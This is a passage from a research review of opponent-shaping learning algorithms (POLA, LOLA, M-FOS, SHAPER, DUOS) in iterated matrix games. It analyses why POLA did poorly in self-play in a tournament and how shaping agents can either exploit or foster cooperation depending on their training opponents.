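In 2022, POLA agents learned tit-for-tat with each other. In the tournament, they scored 3.75 a round against a naive learner but came sixth of nine in self-play, barely ahead of naive learning. A programming error is unlikely to explain the self-play result, because with known policies, Lee and colleagues' version of outer POLA matched the original code to within $10^{-9}$ and reproduced its IPD results. However, the tournament's conditions differed from those of the 2022 experiments in several ways.

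The range of payoffs was five times as wide as in the 2022 game. Lee and colleagues compensated by making POLA's steps five times smaller and its penalty weight five times larger, so the scale alone should not matter. The new payoffs also changed the incentives. When both agents cooperate, an agent that defects gains 2 points at once but loses 3 if the other then stops cooperating. Cooperation is therefore worthwhile only if the opponent's degree of reciprocity exceeds 2/3, compared with 1/2 in the main 2022 setting. But POLA had also found tit-for-tat in 2022 when the threshold was 0.82, so the change in incentives is unlikely to be the main cause.

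Agents in the tournament had little time to learn. They started from random policies and played 50 matches, with 49 updates between them, and every match counted towards the score. Zhao and colleagues had examined policies only at the end of training. Two POLA agents that needed 40 matches to start cooperating would look successful by that 2022 standard but do poorly in the tournament.

POLA also had to estimate the opponent's policy from 20 rounds per match. The model took 50 gradient steps after the first match but only one after each later match, so it could easily lag behind an opponent that was changing quickly. In the 2022 test of opponent modelling with memory-one policies, by contrast, Zhao and colleagues fitted the model directly to the opponent's true policy. LOLA used the same kind of model as POLA in the tournament and did better in self-play, so modelling errors can fully explain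 the difference only if they hurt POLA more. That is plausible, because POLA takes up to 5,000 optimisation steps against the estimated opponent before each match, which can amplify an error that would have little effect on a single LOLA step.

POLA's assumptions fit the naive learner almost perfectly. The naive learner took one exact gradient step after each match, and POLA predicted one gradient step of the same size. In self-play the prediction was wrong because the other agent was also running a long optimisation. Chicken showed a similar split. POLA earned 3.87 a round against the naive learner, close to the maximum of 4, but had one of the lowest self-play scores. In the Stag Hunt, where both agents prefer the same outcome, it came second in the tournament and did well in self-play. The poor self-play results look like two agents each trying to exploit the other, but Lee and colleagues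 did not publish POLA's learned policies or vary the conditions one at a time, so the cause remains uncertain.

### Cooperation and exploitation come from the same ability

An agent that can teach its opponent to cooperate can also choose how much to give in return. M-FOS starts with tit-for-tat against a naive learner and drops it once the opponent cooperates. Whether the opponent does better or worse than it would against another naive learner depends partly on the game. SHAPER reduced naive learners' payoff to −2.8 in the ordinary IPD but nearly quadrupled their earnings in IPD in the Matrix.

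It also depends on the opponents a shaper has trained with. The M-FOS agents in the IPD tournament had trained only against naive learners and scored 0.01 in self-play. When Lee and colleagues trained M-FOS with the original schedule, which gradually replaces naive learners with other M-FOS agents, it scored 1.03 on the same scale, slightly above DUOS. Each agent in that training maximised only its own reward. The same algorithm therefore produced exploiters or cooperators depending on its training opponents.

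An agent can try to protect itself by refusing to give in, but it may earn less. In Chicken, M-FOS learned to go straight. DUOS with its IPD rule mostly went straight too, so the two kept crashing and DUOS earned only 0.11 a round. A version trained on Chicken swerved and earned 0.98, but M-FOS then earned 3.87. Lee and colleagues also trained new opponents to exploit each rule. Against the rule that swerved, these opponents earned 0.89 a round more than tit-for-tat would have, compared with 0.02 more against the IPD rule. Swerving is clearly better for an agent that meets an exploiter only once, but if exploiters keep learning from the agents they meet, it also teaches them to go straight.
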